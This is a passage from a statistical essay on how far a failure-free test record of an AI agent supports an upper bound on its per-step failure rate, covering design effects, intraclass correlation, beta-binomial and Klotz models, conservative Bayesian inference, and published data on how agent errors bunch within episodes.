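| Tasks on which the agent fails | Clean test record | Real use | Predicted upper bound | True chance |
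|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 tasks of 50 steps | One task of 50 steps | 2.95% | 3% |
| 3% | 100 tasks of 50 steps | 50 tasks of one step | 2.95% | 78% |
| 0.06% | 5,000 tasks of one step | One task of 50 steps | 2.95% | 0.06% |

In the top row, the two errors almost cancel because failures bunch in the same way in testing and in use. The middle row is the dangerous one because the tester has taken a bound from long, highly correlated episodes and applied it to many short tasks, each a new chance to hit a bad one. In the bottom row, the tester is far too cautious.

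Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi appear to disagree with part of this, finding that assuming independence gives optimistic results for software in operation whenever failures cluster. Their result differs because they fix the chance of a failure after a successful run, so clustering adds failures. If that chance is 0.1%, and a failed run has a 90% chance of leading to another, the overall failure rate is about 1%. Strigini and Littlewood fix the overall rate instead, so clustering concentrates the same number of failures in fewer missions.

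Only the correlation in testing matters for a claim about p based on a failure-free record. In a more general analysis, Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence supports cautious claims only sometimes, depending on how reliable the software is, the order of its successes and failures, and the type of dependence.

### What a step-counted claim should state

A reader can judge a bound such as 0.06% per step only if the tester also reports:

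- what counts as one step, preferably in a unit that the user would recognise, such as an email or a change to a file;
- how many episodes the steps came from, and how the tester chose the tasks;
- why failures will not bunch in real use, either because a failure ends the episode there too or because there is evidence that bursts are short, in which case the bound should include a factor for their average size;
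- how many of the steps were of an especially dangerous type, with a separate bound for those;
- the length and type of episode over which the rate is an average.

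## Discounting steps by their correlation

Counting by episode treats an episode's 50 steps as one trial, and counting by step treats them as 50. Survey statisticians have long used a formula for cases in between. When they interview several people in each village, the tenth interview adds less information than the first because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The formula takes one extra number, the correlation within a group, and converts the correlated steps into a smaller number of independent ones.

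### The design effect

Verity's *The Design Effect* gives an example with five sites and 50 people tested at each. The sites have 15, 10, 1, 2 and 7 positive results, which vary far more than chance would normally produce if all 250 people had the same probability of testing positive. The variance of the estimated prevalence is about 5.6 times what it would be for 250 independent people, a ratio called the design effect. Dividing 250 by 5.6 gives an effective sample size of about 45, the number of independent people who would have given an equally precise estimate.

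The design effect depends on how similar members of the same group are, usually measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the average correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same group, such as two steps of one episode. It is 0 if the steps are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to several texts by the same person, defines the ICC as the share of the total variance that lies between groups and credits the design effect to Kish (1965).

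If one step of an episode has failed, the chance that another step, picked at random from the same episode, has also failed is p + (1 − p) × ICC. When failures are rare, p is small and this chance is almost the ICC itself. Even an ICC of 0.1 then means that failures are heavily bunched, since a failed step has, on average, about five other failed steps among the remaining 49 in its episode.

The formula for the design effect comes from the variance of a sum. Let S be the number of failed steps in an episode of m steps.

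1. A single step's outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance v = p(1 − p).
2. The variance of S is the sum of the m single variances and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of steps.
3. The covariances average ICC × v, so Var(S) = mv[1 + (m − 1) × ICC].
4. The variances of N independent episodes add up. Dividing the total number of failures by the Nm steps gives an estimate of p with variance v[1 + (m − 1) × ICC]/(Nm).
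5. An estimate from n independent steps has variance v/n. The two variances are equal when

n = Nm/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

The denominator is the design effect and n is the effective sample size. To bound the failure rate from a clean record, the tester uses n in the exact formula in place of the number of trials. The table shows the results for 100 clean episodes of 50 steps each.

| ICC | Design effect | Effective steps | 95% upper bound on p |
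|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.060% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 3,356 | 0.089% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 847 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 2.95% |

The top row matches the count by step, and the bottom row gives the episode count of 100. Most of the reduction happens at low correlations. An ICC of 0.01 cuts the effective number of steps by a third, and 0.1 cuts it by five-sixths. At the same ICC, the reduction is greater for larger groups. Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for test prompts written in groups of 10 with an ICC of 0.1, and 3.4 for groups of 25. Readers can seldom do this calculation for published tests. Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures for leading AI models, and none reported how the results depended on each other.

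When episodes differ in length, m should be replaced by the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* considers the average group size a reasonable substitute, but Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the average makes the variance too low when the correlation is positive, because long groups contain more pairs. In the earlier example of 90 episodes with 40 steps and 10 with 140, the mean length is 50 but the weighted length is 68. With an ICC of 0.1, using the weighted length instead of the mean lowers the effective number of steps from 847 to 649. This correction still assumes that long episodes have the same failure rate per step as short ones, so it doesn't cover an agent that fails only in long episodes.

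The ICC must also be calculated from the failures themselves. More plentiful data, such as quality scores for each step, can miss the correlation between failures, because scores that are nearly uncorrelated overall can still reach their extremes together. Noonan found this in a comparable case, using 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by the paragraph they referred to. A model's scores for questions on the same paragraph had an estimated correlation of almost exactly zero, but the correlation was 0.064 when Noonan recorded only whether each score was in the top tenth.

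### A ceiling on what longer episodes add

If the ICC stays fixed, lengthening the episodes soon adds little, because the effective number of steps approaches N/ICC as m grows. For 100 episodes and an ICC of 0.1, the limit is 1,000, and 50-step episodes already provide 847. The limit equals the number of episodes only if the ICC is 1, so at any lower ICC, a tester who counts each episode as one trial of p is too cautious.

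Fosgate (2006), in *Modified Exact Sample Size for Test Validation Studies*, plots this ceiling for animals in herds, with an ICC of 0.0428 and a target equal to the information from 148 independent animals. Six herds can never reach the target, because their ceiling is 6/0.0428, or 140. By Fosgate's formula, seven herds would need 213 animals each, about 1,500 in total, while ten herds would need 39 each, or 390 in total.

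Some statisticians would skip the discount and rely on the number of groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of 600 segments from 30 brain-wave recordings, with 20 segments per recording and a correlation of 0.6, which makes the effective sample size about 48. The guide recommends treating the number of independent groups, here the 30 recordings, as the main sample size, because the correlation is rarely known precisely and can differ between people. This reduces the sample size from 48 to 30 in the example, but from 847 to 100 for an agent with an ICC of 0.1.

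The ceiling depends on the ICC staying fixed as episodes get longer. Verity prefers the ICC to the design effect for describing a population because it doesn't change with the number of people tested at each site. This holds when people are picked at random from a site, but steps come in order, and two randomly chosen steps are further apart on average in a longer episode, so the ICC can fall. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8, and each further step of distance multiplies it by 0.8. The ICC is then 0.147 for 50-step episodes but only 0.016 for 500-step episodes. Lengthening 100 episodes from 50 to 500 steps would raise the effective number of steps from 610 to about 5,600. A tester who kept using 0.147 would calculate only 673.

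*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows for something similar in teams of AI agents that come to agree by discussing a question. Its formula for a team's effective size includes a parameter for how fast the correlation between agents falls as the team grows, and the effective size has a fixed ceiling only if that correlation doesn't fall. Some of the correlation between an agent's steps probably fades and some probably lasts for the whole episode, and the lasting part still sets a ceiling on the effective number of steps.

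### Variance and the chance of a clean record

The derivation shows that 847 independent steps would estimate p with the same variance as the correlated steps. But a bound from a failure-free record depends on the probability that no step fails, not on that variance. Noonan describes the effective sample size as an equivalence of variance only and argues that it varies with the question, so a dataset has no single one. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 or so rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. According to Kaur, using the effective sample size in the formula for independent trials gives only a rough approximation.

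The substitution can give badly wrong results in other calculations. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) proposes asking an AI system the same question K times and ranking the answers by frequency. If the answers are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance that the most common answer is wrong shrinks exponentially as K grows. For answers with correlation ρ, Mouzouni replaces K in the formula for this chance with K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

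Suppose that each answer is right 90% of the time and the system gives 100 answers. On one occasion in 100, a fault in its cache returns the same answer all 100 times. The correlation is then 0.01, so the 100 answers count as about 50, and the adjusted formula limits the chance of a wrong majority to about 1 in 10 million. The true chance is about 1 in 1,000, because the fault occurs 1% of the time and the repeated answer is wrong in a tenth of those cases. (Mouzouni's main guarantee doesn't rely on this formula.)

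For a clean record, the error is almost always in the safe direction. By definition, the design effect is Var(S) divided by mp(1 − p). The variance of S is E[S²] − (E[S])², where E[ ] denotes an average over all episodes, and E[S] = mp. When failures are rare, (E[S])² is negligible and 1 − p is nearly 1, so

design effect ≈ E[S²]/E[S].

The correct divisor for a clean record is b, the average number of failed steps in a failing episode, because p = Qb/m. The ratio E[S²]/E[S] is also an average number of failed steps, but it weights each failing episode by its number of failed steps instead of equally, so an episode with 50 failures counts 50 times as much as an episode with one. The ratio equals b + Var(S | S > 0)/b, so it can't be smaller than b.

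Suppose that 99 out of every 100 failing episodes have a single failed step, and all 50 steps fail in the other. Then b is 1.49. But 50 of the 149 failed steps belong to the same episode, so the number of failed steps per episode, averaged over failed steps, is (99 × 1 + 50 × 50)/149, or 17.4. With 100 clean episodes, the bound on p is 0.088% using b and 1.04% using the design effect. The episodes in which all 50 steps fail account for nearly all of the variance but hardly change how often an episode is clean.

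A tester who knows only the ICC can't do much better than the discount, because b and the design effect agree when every failing episode has the same number of failures. Dropping terms in the approximation can make the bound too low, but by no more than about 1.5% of its value for 100 episodes. Someone with records of earlier failures would do better to estimate b directly. In the example, leaving out the one disastrous episode would lower b only from 1.49 to 1, but it would lower the design effect from 17.4 to 1.

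Kaur also objects that the exact formula needs a whole number of trials, but an effective sample size is usually a fraction. This seems unimportant for a record with no failures, because 1 − 0.05^(1/n) works for any positive n, and rounding 847.5 to a whole number barely changes the result.

### A separate failure rate for each episode

Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each episode draws its own failure rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its steps then fail independently at that rate. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (Nath, Saha and Wang, 2022) describes clustered medical data in a similar way, with rates that have mean p and variance p(1 − p) × ICC. If p is 0.35% and the ICC is 0.1, the standard deviation of the rates is 1.9%, more than five times their mean. Most episodes must then have rates close to zero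 and a few must have very high ones.

The model gives the chance of a clean episode directly. Let A = (1 − ICC)/ICC, which is 9 when the ICC is 0.1.

1. The first step fails with probability p.
2. Each clean step is slight evidence that this episode has a low failure rate. After j clean steps, the next step fails with probability pA/(A + j).
3. The chance that all m steps are clean is the product of the terms 1 − pA/(A + j), for j from 0 to m − 1.
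4. For small p, this product is about e^(−pK), where

K = A × [1/A + 1/(A + 1) + … + 1/(A + m − 1)].

An episode has about the same chance of being failure-free as K independent steps, so K is the effective number of steps per episode. With an ICC of 0.1, the first step counts in full, the tenth as half a step and the fiftieth as less than a sixth. All 50 steps together count as 17.4 effective steps per episode, or 1,736 in 100 episodes. The bound on p is then 0.17%, about half the 0.35% that the design effect gives.

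The gap widens as episodes get longer, as the table shows for 100 clean episodes with an ICC of 0.1.

| Steps per episode | Effective steps (design effect) | Bound on p | Effective steps (beta-binomial) | Bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 847 | 0.35% | 1,736 | 0.17% |
| 500 | 982 | 0.30% | 3,682 | 0.081% |
| 5,000 | 998 | 0.30% | 5,740 | 0.052% |

The beta-binomial count grows logarithmically without a ceiling, and making the episodes ten times longer adds about 20 effective steps to each. It has no ceiling because under a beta distribution no episode has a failure rate of exactly zero. Every episode would fail if it ran long enough, so a long clean episode is evidence that failures are rare in general. This doesn't hold if there are some tasks the agent cannot fail. Thousands of clean steps on such a task would give no information about the tasks where it does fail.

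Suppose instead that the agent never fails on most tasks and fails at about 10% of its steps on the rest. The ICC is again 0.1. Nearly every 50-step episode on the failure-prone tasks would contain at least one failure, and the average would be about five. In this case, 100 clean episodes support a bound of 0.30%, but a tester who used the beta-binomial model would have reported only 0.17%.

Kaur's advice therefore seems doubtful for clean records, even though the beta-binomial, unlike the discount, is a proper probability model. The beta-binomial's lower bound comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, which a record with no failures can't confirm. A tester who has seen many earlier failures might be able to justify that assumption. Otherwise the design effect is safer, provided the ICC is right.

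### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. Veterinarians test a sample of animals and, if they find no infection, must work out what the negative results show about the rest. Infection clusters in herds, much as failures might cluster in episodes, and the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health tells them to account for this clustering in both the design and the analysis of their surveys.

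Surveys that estimate how common a disease is often use the design effect. *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds* describes a study in northern Nigeria whose researchers expected about 40% of herds to be infected. They would have needed 93 farms if the farms were independent. With about 13 farms in each local area and an assumed correlation of 0.15, the design effect was 2.8, which raised the number to 261. Adjusting the variance is appropriate here because the researchers expected many positives and wanted a precise estimate.

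Kopacka's *FFD*, a guide to planning software, explains a different method that surveys often use to show that a disease is absent. The planner assumes what share of herds would be infected if the disease were present, and what share of animals would be infected in each of those herds. In one example, the planner assumes that 0.2% of 15,000 herds are infected, with 20% of the animals infected in each infected herd. The test detects 90% of infected animals.

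1. An animal picked at random from an infected herd has an 18% chance of testing positive.
2. If the veterinarians test seven animals from a large infected herd, they have a 75% chance of at least one positive. The planner asked for at least 70%.
3. With a 70% chance of detecting each infected herd, they need to visit 2,036 herds to have a 95% chance of finding the disease.

Testing every animal in each herd would reduce the number of herds only to about 1,420. That many would still be needed because infected herds are rare, which more testing within a herd can't change. The conclusion is also about herds, like a claim about Q. Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, also express their requirement in farms. They calculate that Swiss authorities would need to test 1,241 high-risk farms for a 99% chance of detecting a cattle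 disease present in 0.2% of herds.

The same method can give a bound for individual animals. A plan in *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* is designed to detect the disease if 5% of herds are infected, with 30% of the animals infected in each. It requires testing nine animals from each of 62 herds, or 558 in total. At those rates, 1.5% of all animals would be infected and the ICC would be about 0.29. The table compares the bounds that different methods would give if all 558 animals tested negative on a perfect test.

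| Method | 95% upper bound on the share of infected animals |
|---|---|
| Counting all 558 animals as independent | 0.54% |
| Beta-binomial model | 1.1% |
| The survey's own two-rate model | 1.5% |
| Design effect | 1.8% |
| Counting herds, with every animal infected in an infected herd | 4.7% |

The survey's model is the same as the example of an agent that fails at 10% of its steps on bad tasks and never on other tasks, and the methods rank in the same order. The design effect is slightly cautious, while the beta-binomial model is too optimistic if infection follows the assumed pattern.

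In the two-rate model, the ICC of a rare disease is almost equal to the share of animals infected within an infected herd, so veterinarians can use something they can observe in an outbreak in place of a correlation. Kopacka notes that this share usually comes from surveys or expert opinion. *Seroprevalence and Risk Factors of Contagious Bovine Pleuropneumonia*, a study of Ethiopian cattle, cites Otte and Gumm's finding that the ICC rarely exceeds 0.20 for most infectious diseases, which gives a rough upper limit. For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the share of steps that fail once an episode has gone wrong.

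## When the correlation is unknown

A failure-free test can't supply that share, because none of its episodes went wrong. It can't supply the ICC either, because without failures the variance between episodes and the total variance are both zero, so the estimate is 0/0. It is still 0/0 after 50,000 failure-free steps. The tester has to take a correlation from other data, assume one, or find a bound that holds for any correlation.

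### What survey statisticians do with a count of zero

Government statisticians face the same problem when a clustered survey finds nobody with a rare condition. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed an interval for such surveys. It uses the exact Clopper–Pearson formula with an effective sample size estimated from the survey itself. Leaving aside a factor that allows for a small number of clusters, the estimate is

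n* = f(1 − f)/(estimated variance of f),

where f is the share of positive results. If f is zero, so is the estimated variance, and n* is again 0/0. In a passage that *tables with zeroes* (2022) quotes, Stuart Lipsitz and colleagues describe a similar breakdown in a popular test for whether two survey answers are related. Its design effect depends on the inverse of each cell count, so a single empty cell makes it undefined.

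Agencies drop the correction for correlation when the count is zero. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) tells analysts to use the actual number of respondents in that case, and to send the estimate to a reviewer who decides whether to publish it. *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits* (Ashley, Lee and Barden) describes the same substitution at the US Government Accountability Office. For 100 failure-free episodes of 50 steps, this substitution would set n to 5,000 and give an upper bound of 0.06%, the same as treating every step as independent.

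Graubard and Korn themselves warned that this can give a limit that is far too low, in an example that Ashley and colleagues quote. A population consists of clusters of 100 units. Every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters, and no unit is positive in the rest. A survey of ten whole clusters will find no positives 35% of the time. When that happens, the formula with n = 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true share is 10%. Counting the ten clusters as ten trials gives a limit of 25.9%, which is very loose but correct.

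Ashley and colleagues also found the problem in simulated audits. In a design that sampled one small group of transactions much more heavily than the rest, the intervals missed the true error rate too often, and the misses came from samples with an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

The substitution is defensible when an agency has a person review every zero before publication. A tester who makes it without that review is assuming that the steps are uncorrelated, and data with no failures can't contradict that assumption.

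### Borrowing the correlation from commoner errors

A tester with error logs could measure the ICC on frequent errors, such as badly formatted commands, and apply it to the serious failures that never appeared in the test. This assumes that the ICC stays about the same when errors become rare. One population that Ashley and colleagues constructed shows how much the ICC can change as errors become rarer. They divided 20,000 transactions into 200 groups, put 90% of the errors in half the groups, and sampled ten transactions from each group they selected. The last column of the table is calculated from their design effects.

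| Error rate | Design effect | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 2.93 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 6.78 | 0.64 |

In every row, the errors split nine to one between the two halves, but the ICC falls steeply as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be about 0.0006. Someone who used an ICC of 0.64 for rare errors with this split would be far too cautious.

The borrowed ICC can also be much too low. Suppose an agent makes isolated slips at 5% of its steps and, in one episode out of 1,000, fails at every step. The ICC of all its errors together is only 0.019. The developer then fixes the slips, and the new version completes 100 episodes of 50 steps without a failure. An ICC of 0.019 gives an upper bound on p of 0.11%. But the only failures left are the ones that fill a whole episode, so the ICC is now 1 and the correct bound is 2.95%.

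Both cases are artificial, so we can't tell from them which error is more likely with real agents. They do show that using a borrowed ICC requires an argument that the rare failures spread through an episode in much the same way as the common ones.

### A model with one extra number

Software reliability researchers have mostly described correlation as dependence between consecutive trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses Klotz's 1973 model, whose two parameters are the failure rate p and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The paper applies the model to successive demands on a safety system, but the trials can equally well be an agent's steps.

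The chance of a clean record follows in four steps:

1. Let q be the chance that a failure follows a success. A failed step comes after either a failure or a success, so p = pλ + (1 − p)q, which gives q = (1 − λ)p/(1 − p).
2. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − p, and each later step succeeds after a success with probability 1 − q.
3. The chance that all n steps are clean is therefore (1 − p)(1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1).
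4. For small p, this is about e^(−pK), where K = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ).

K is the effective number of steps. The first step counts in full and each later one counts as 1 − λ of a step, because a clean step after another clean step only shows that no burst of failures began there. Steps are independent when λ = p, and failures cluster when λ is higher. The table applies the model to 100 clean episodes of 50 steps, each starting independently.

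| λ | Average burst if nothing interrupts it | Effective steps per episode | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50 | 0.060% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 25.5 | 0.12% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 5.9 | 0.51% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.49 | 2.0% |
| 1 | endless | 1 | 2.95% |

A clean record is equally likely under every row, so, as with b, it is no evidence for one value of λ over another.

Even a tester who knew λ could get the wrong bound, because in the model a step's chance of failure depends only on the step before it. The earlier example agent, which fails at 10% of its steps on bad tasks and never on other tasks, has a λ of 0.1, since a failure is followed by another failure 10% of the time. The model gives a bound of 0.066%, but the correct bound is 0.30%. The agent's failures are scattered through the episode instead of coming in unbroken runs, so looking only at neighbouring steps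 misses most of the bunching.

The model also keeps the failure rate constant from the first step to the last. With λ = 1, an episode fails either at every step or at none. An agent that works correctly until a random step and then fails at every step after that would fail on about half the steps in each failing episode on average, so the bound would be about 1.5%. Salako and Zhao acknowledge both limitations and suggest testing any conclusion against a slightly more general model.

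### Why more clean tests can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao ask how much confidence an assessor can keep while doubting that the trials are independent, rather than trying to estimate λ. People can rarely justify a complete prior, so in their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the trials are independent. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

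The paper's main example uses a target failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the figure set for a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. It compares three assessors, each with a different beta distribution for p. All three distributions have a mean of 1 in 10,000, but the assessors begin 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assessor also gives a 5% probability to negative correlation between successive tests and 5% to positive correlation.

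If the assessors ignored these doubts, their confidence would climb towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. When they include the doubts, the conservative figure for their confidence climbs more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The table shows approximate figures for the middle assessor, calculated from Salako and Zhao's formula.

| Clean tests | Confidence assuming independence | Conservative confidence |
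|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The fall comes from the 5% doubt about positive correlation. The worst prior gives all of that 5% to systems that just miss the target and have λ = 1, so they pass every test or fail every test. If p is 1 in 10,000, such a system has a 0.9999 probability of a clean record, however many tests are run. For a better system with independent failures, that probability shrinks as tests accumulate. At p = 1 in 100,000, it is 90% after 10,000 tests, 37% after 100,000 and 0.005% after a million. After enough tests, a clean record is more likely from the system that just misses the target than from almost any system that meets it.

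Some ordinary mistakes would produce the same record as a system with λ = 1. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be too easy and a checking procedure that misses failures. In both cases, no failures would be recorded however long the testing continued.

The fall all the way to zero is harder to accept because it depends on assigning all the doubt about positive correlation to systems that miss the target. If the middle assessor thought that good and bad systems were equally likely to have λ = 1, a very long clean record would bring their confidence back to about 63%, where it started. That seems a more natural result, since extra tests add almost no information at λ = 1. It also matters that λ can be exactly 1. If the assessor could rule out values above 0.99, the conservative confidence would drop below 40% at around a million tests but recover to above 99% by ten million.

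### Which doubts matter

Doubt about negative correlation makes no visible difference to any of these results. Salako and Zhao explain that a long clean record is evidence against negative correlation. A simpler reason may be that, in the Klotz formula, the effective count at λ = 0 is almost the same as under independence when p is small. At p = 1 in 10,000, the chances of 100,000 clean tests under the two assumptions differ by only 0.1% in relative terms.

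Positive correlation matters even when the assessor considers it very unlikely. In their second paper, Salako and Zhao give 99% bounds for 100,000 failure-free tests. In one case, the assessor initially believes that the system's failure rate is probably at most 1 in 100,000 but can't be zero. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound on p is 0.0047%. A 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation raises it to 10%.

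The gap is much smaller if the assessor believes that the system might contain no faults at all. A perfect system passes every test with certainty, so it never becomes a worse explanation of the record than a system with λ = 1. Suppose that the assessor starts 70% confident that the system is perfect and gives positive correlation 5%. By Salako and Zhao's formula, the conservative confidence in the target of 1 in 10,000 then rises towards

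0.70/(0.70 + 0.9999 × 0.05) = 93.3%

and stays there. It never reaches certainty, because no number of clean tests can separate a perfect system from one that has λ = 1 and happens to be passing.

Salako and Zhao consider this belief reasonable for a nuclear protection system simple enough to be free of faults, but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. An AI agent is much more like a self-driving car, but the belief could still be reasonable for a particular type of failure, such as deleting files, if the agent has no permission to do so and the tester is fairly sure that the permission system works.

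A few failures during the test would also prevent the collapse. With λ = 1, a system can't produce a mixture of successes and failures, so a single failure among many successes rules out λ = 1. A flawless record can be harder to interpret than a slightly flawed one because it leaves that possibility open. Once λ = 1 is ruled out, confidence can grow towards certainty again, although each failure greatly increases the amount of failure-free testing needed.

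### What restarting adds

Salako and Zhao's example is a single unbroken sequence of tests. An agent's record usually consists of many episodes, and if these are independent, even an agent with λ = 1 has a new chance of failing in each one. Its probability of completing N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N, however long they are, which gives the episode-counted bound, 2.95% for 100 episodes. If the episodes are equally long, no other pattern of failures gives a higher bound, even one that the Klotz model can't describe, because p is never more than Q. Lowering the bound requires some information about how failures bunch.

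When the correlation is unknown, the bound therefore depends on the number of episodes, however many steps each contains. The same 5,000 failure-free steps support a bound of 0.60% if they come from 500 episodes of ten steps, 5.8% if from 50 episodes of 100 steps, and 95% if from one long run. A tester can't get the lower figure for long tasks by splitting them into short ones, because the bound applies only to episodes like those in the test.

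Restarting can also reverse the loss of confidence that Salako and Zhao describe, but only if the episodes are short enough. Suppose a good agent has independent failures with p = 1 in 100,000, while a bad agent has p = 1 in 1,000 and λ = 1. The table shows each agent's chance of a clean record.

| Clean steps | Good agent | Bad agent, one run | Bad agent, restarted every 200 steps | Bad agent, restarted every 50 steps |
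|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 61% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045% | 99.9% | 0.67% | 0.0000002% |

A clean record favours whichever agent has the lower Q. The bad agent spoils 0.1% of episodes whatever their length, while the good agent spoils 0.05% of 50-step episodes but 0.2% of 200-step episodes. A long clean record therefore strongly favours the good agent when restarts come every 50 steps, but favours the bad agent when they come every 200, even though the bad agent's per-step failure rate is a hundred times higher.

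## How far failures bunch together in agent episodes

Only runs that contain failures can show how failures bunch together. Several research teams have recently labelled agent runs step by step, and their data give estimates of b (the average number of failed steps in a failing episode) and λ (the chance that a failed step is immediately followed by another). Most of these estimates concern ordinary mistakes, and there is very little evidence on harmful actions.

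### Planting errors in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's own mistakes lead it to make more, even when the task gets no harder, by planting mistakes in the text the model reads. The model had a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

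The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, so earlier errors in the total didn't count again.

The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and planted errors lowered their accuracy further. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. The paper calls this effect, in which a model does worse after seeing its own apparent mistakes, self-conditioning.

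Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that their training rewards getting the task right more than continuing the text plausibly, and that removing old reasoning from the context may also help. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't prevent the effect, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect.

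Reasoning may not always prevent earlier errors from leading to new ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the contexts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Some of the effect remained even when the models received outside feedback or successfully verified their work.

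The addition task also leaves out errors that later steps rely on, and a reviewer would probably count those later steps as failures too. A reasoning model could see its past errors without becoming more likely to make new ones, and still use the wrong results in later steps.

Sinha and colleagues searched failed agent runs, annotated by another team, for similar patterns in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They found this in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). They warn that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on these tasks.

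These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't give b, but they suggest that a minority of runs could largely determine it. For example, if 20% of failing episodes each contained 25 failed steps (an invented figure) and the rest each contained one, b would be 5.8.

### How often one failed step follows another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of agent runs labelled step by step, with 2,518 runs, nearly all on software-engineering or computer-use tasks. A step counts as an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong given the evidence the agent had, and leads away from a solution. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were errors, compared with 40.4% of those that followed an error. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

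λ is therefore about 0.40 for software engineering and 0.58 for computer use. An unbroken series of errors would last 1.7 or 2.4 steps on average.

Some of this dependence must come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Even if the steps within each run were independent, an error would suggest that the task was hard and the next step more likely to fail. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) deals with this by comparing repeated runs. When an agent made a tool call off the usual path to a solution, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accepts this comparison as causal evidence because it holds the model and task fixed. However, leaving the usual path isn't always a mistake.

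The cause of the bunching does not affect a bound on p, but it matters when a tester wants to apply b to a different model or set of tasks.

How quickly agents recover also affects b. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a simple model, with made-up rates, in which an agent working from an error has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. If it can't recover, it spends an average of 20 steps in this state. If it also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, the average falls to 3.3 steps.

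An earlier error may sometimes even help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within a run to see whether recovering from one helped with the next. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. But an agent may recover from both errors simply because feedback is clear, for example when a failing test shows that a fix is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that agents that noticed their first mistake were hardly more likely to solve the task than agents that didn't, and they attribute recovery mainly to the task and the environment's feedback. A value of b measured where feedback is good is therefore probably too low where feedback is poor.

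### Failed steps per failing episode

The step labels that Rahman and colleagues used to train an error detector are detailed enough to calculate b directly.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 565 | 1,851 |
| Average steps per run | 30 | 31 |
| Runs with at least one failed step | 259 | 829 |
| Failed steps | 737 | 6,257 |
| Failed steps per failing run (b) | 2.8 | 7.5 |
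| b if steps were independent | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The bottom row is well above 1 because errors were common (4.3% of steps in software engineering and 10.9% in computer use), so a run would often contain several by chance. The measured values are still clearly higher.

Dependence between neighbouring steps explains only part of the excess. With the measured λ and runs of average length, the Klotz model from the previous section predicts that b is about 2.3 for software engineering and 4.1 for computer use. The rest of the excess presumably comes from hard tasks, where errors recur throughout a run, and from differences in run length.

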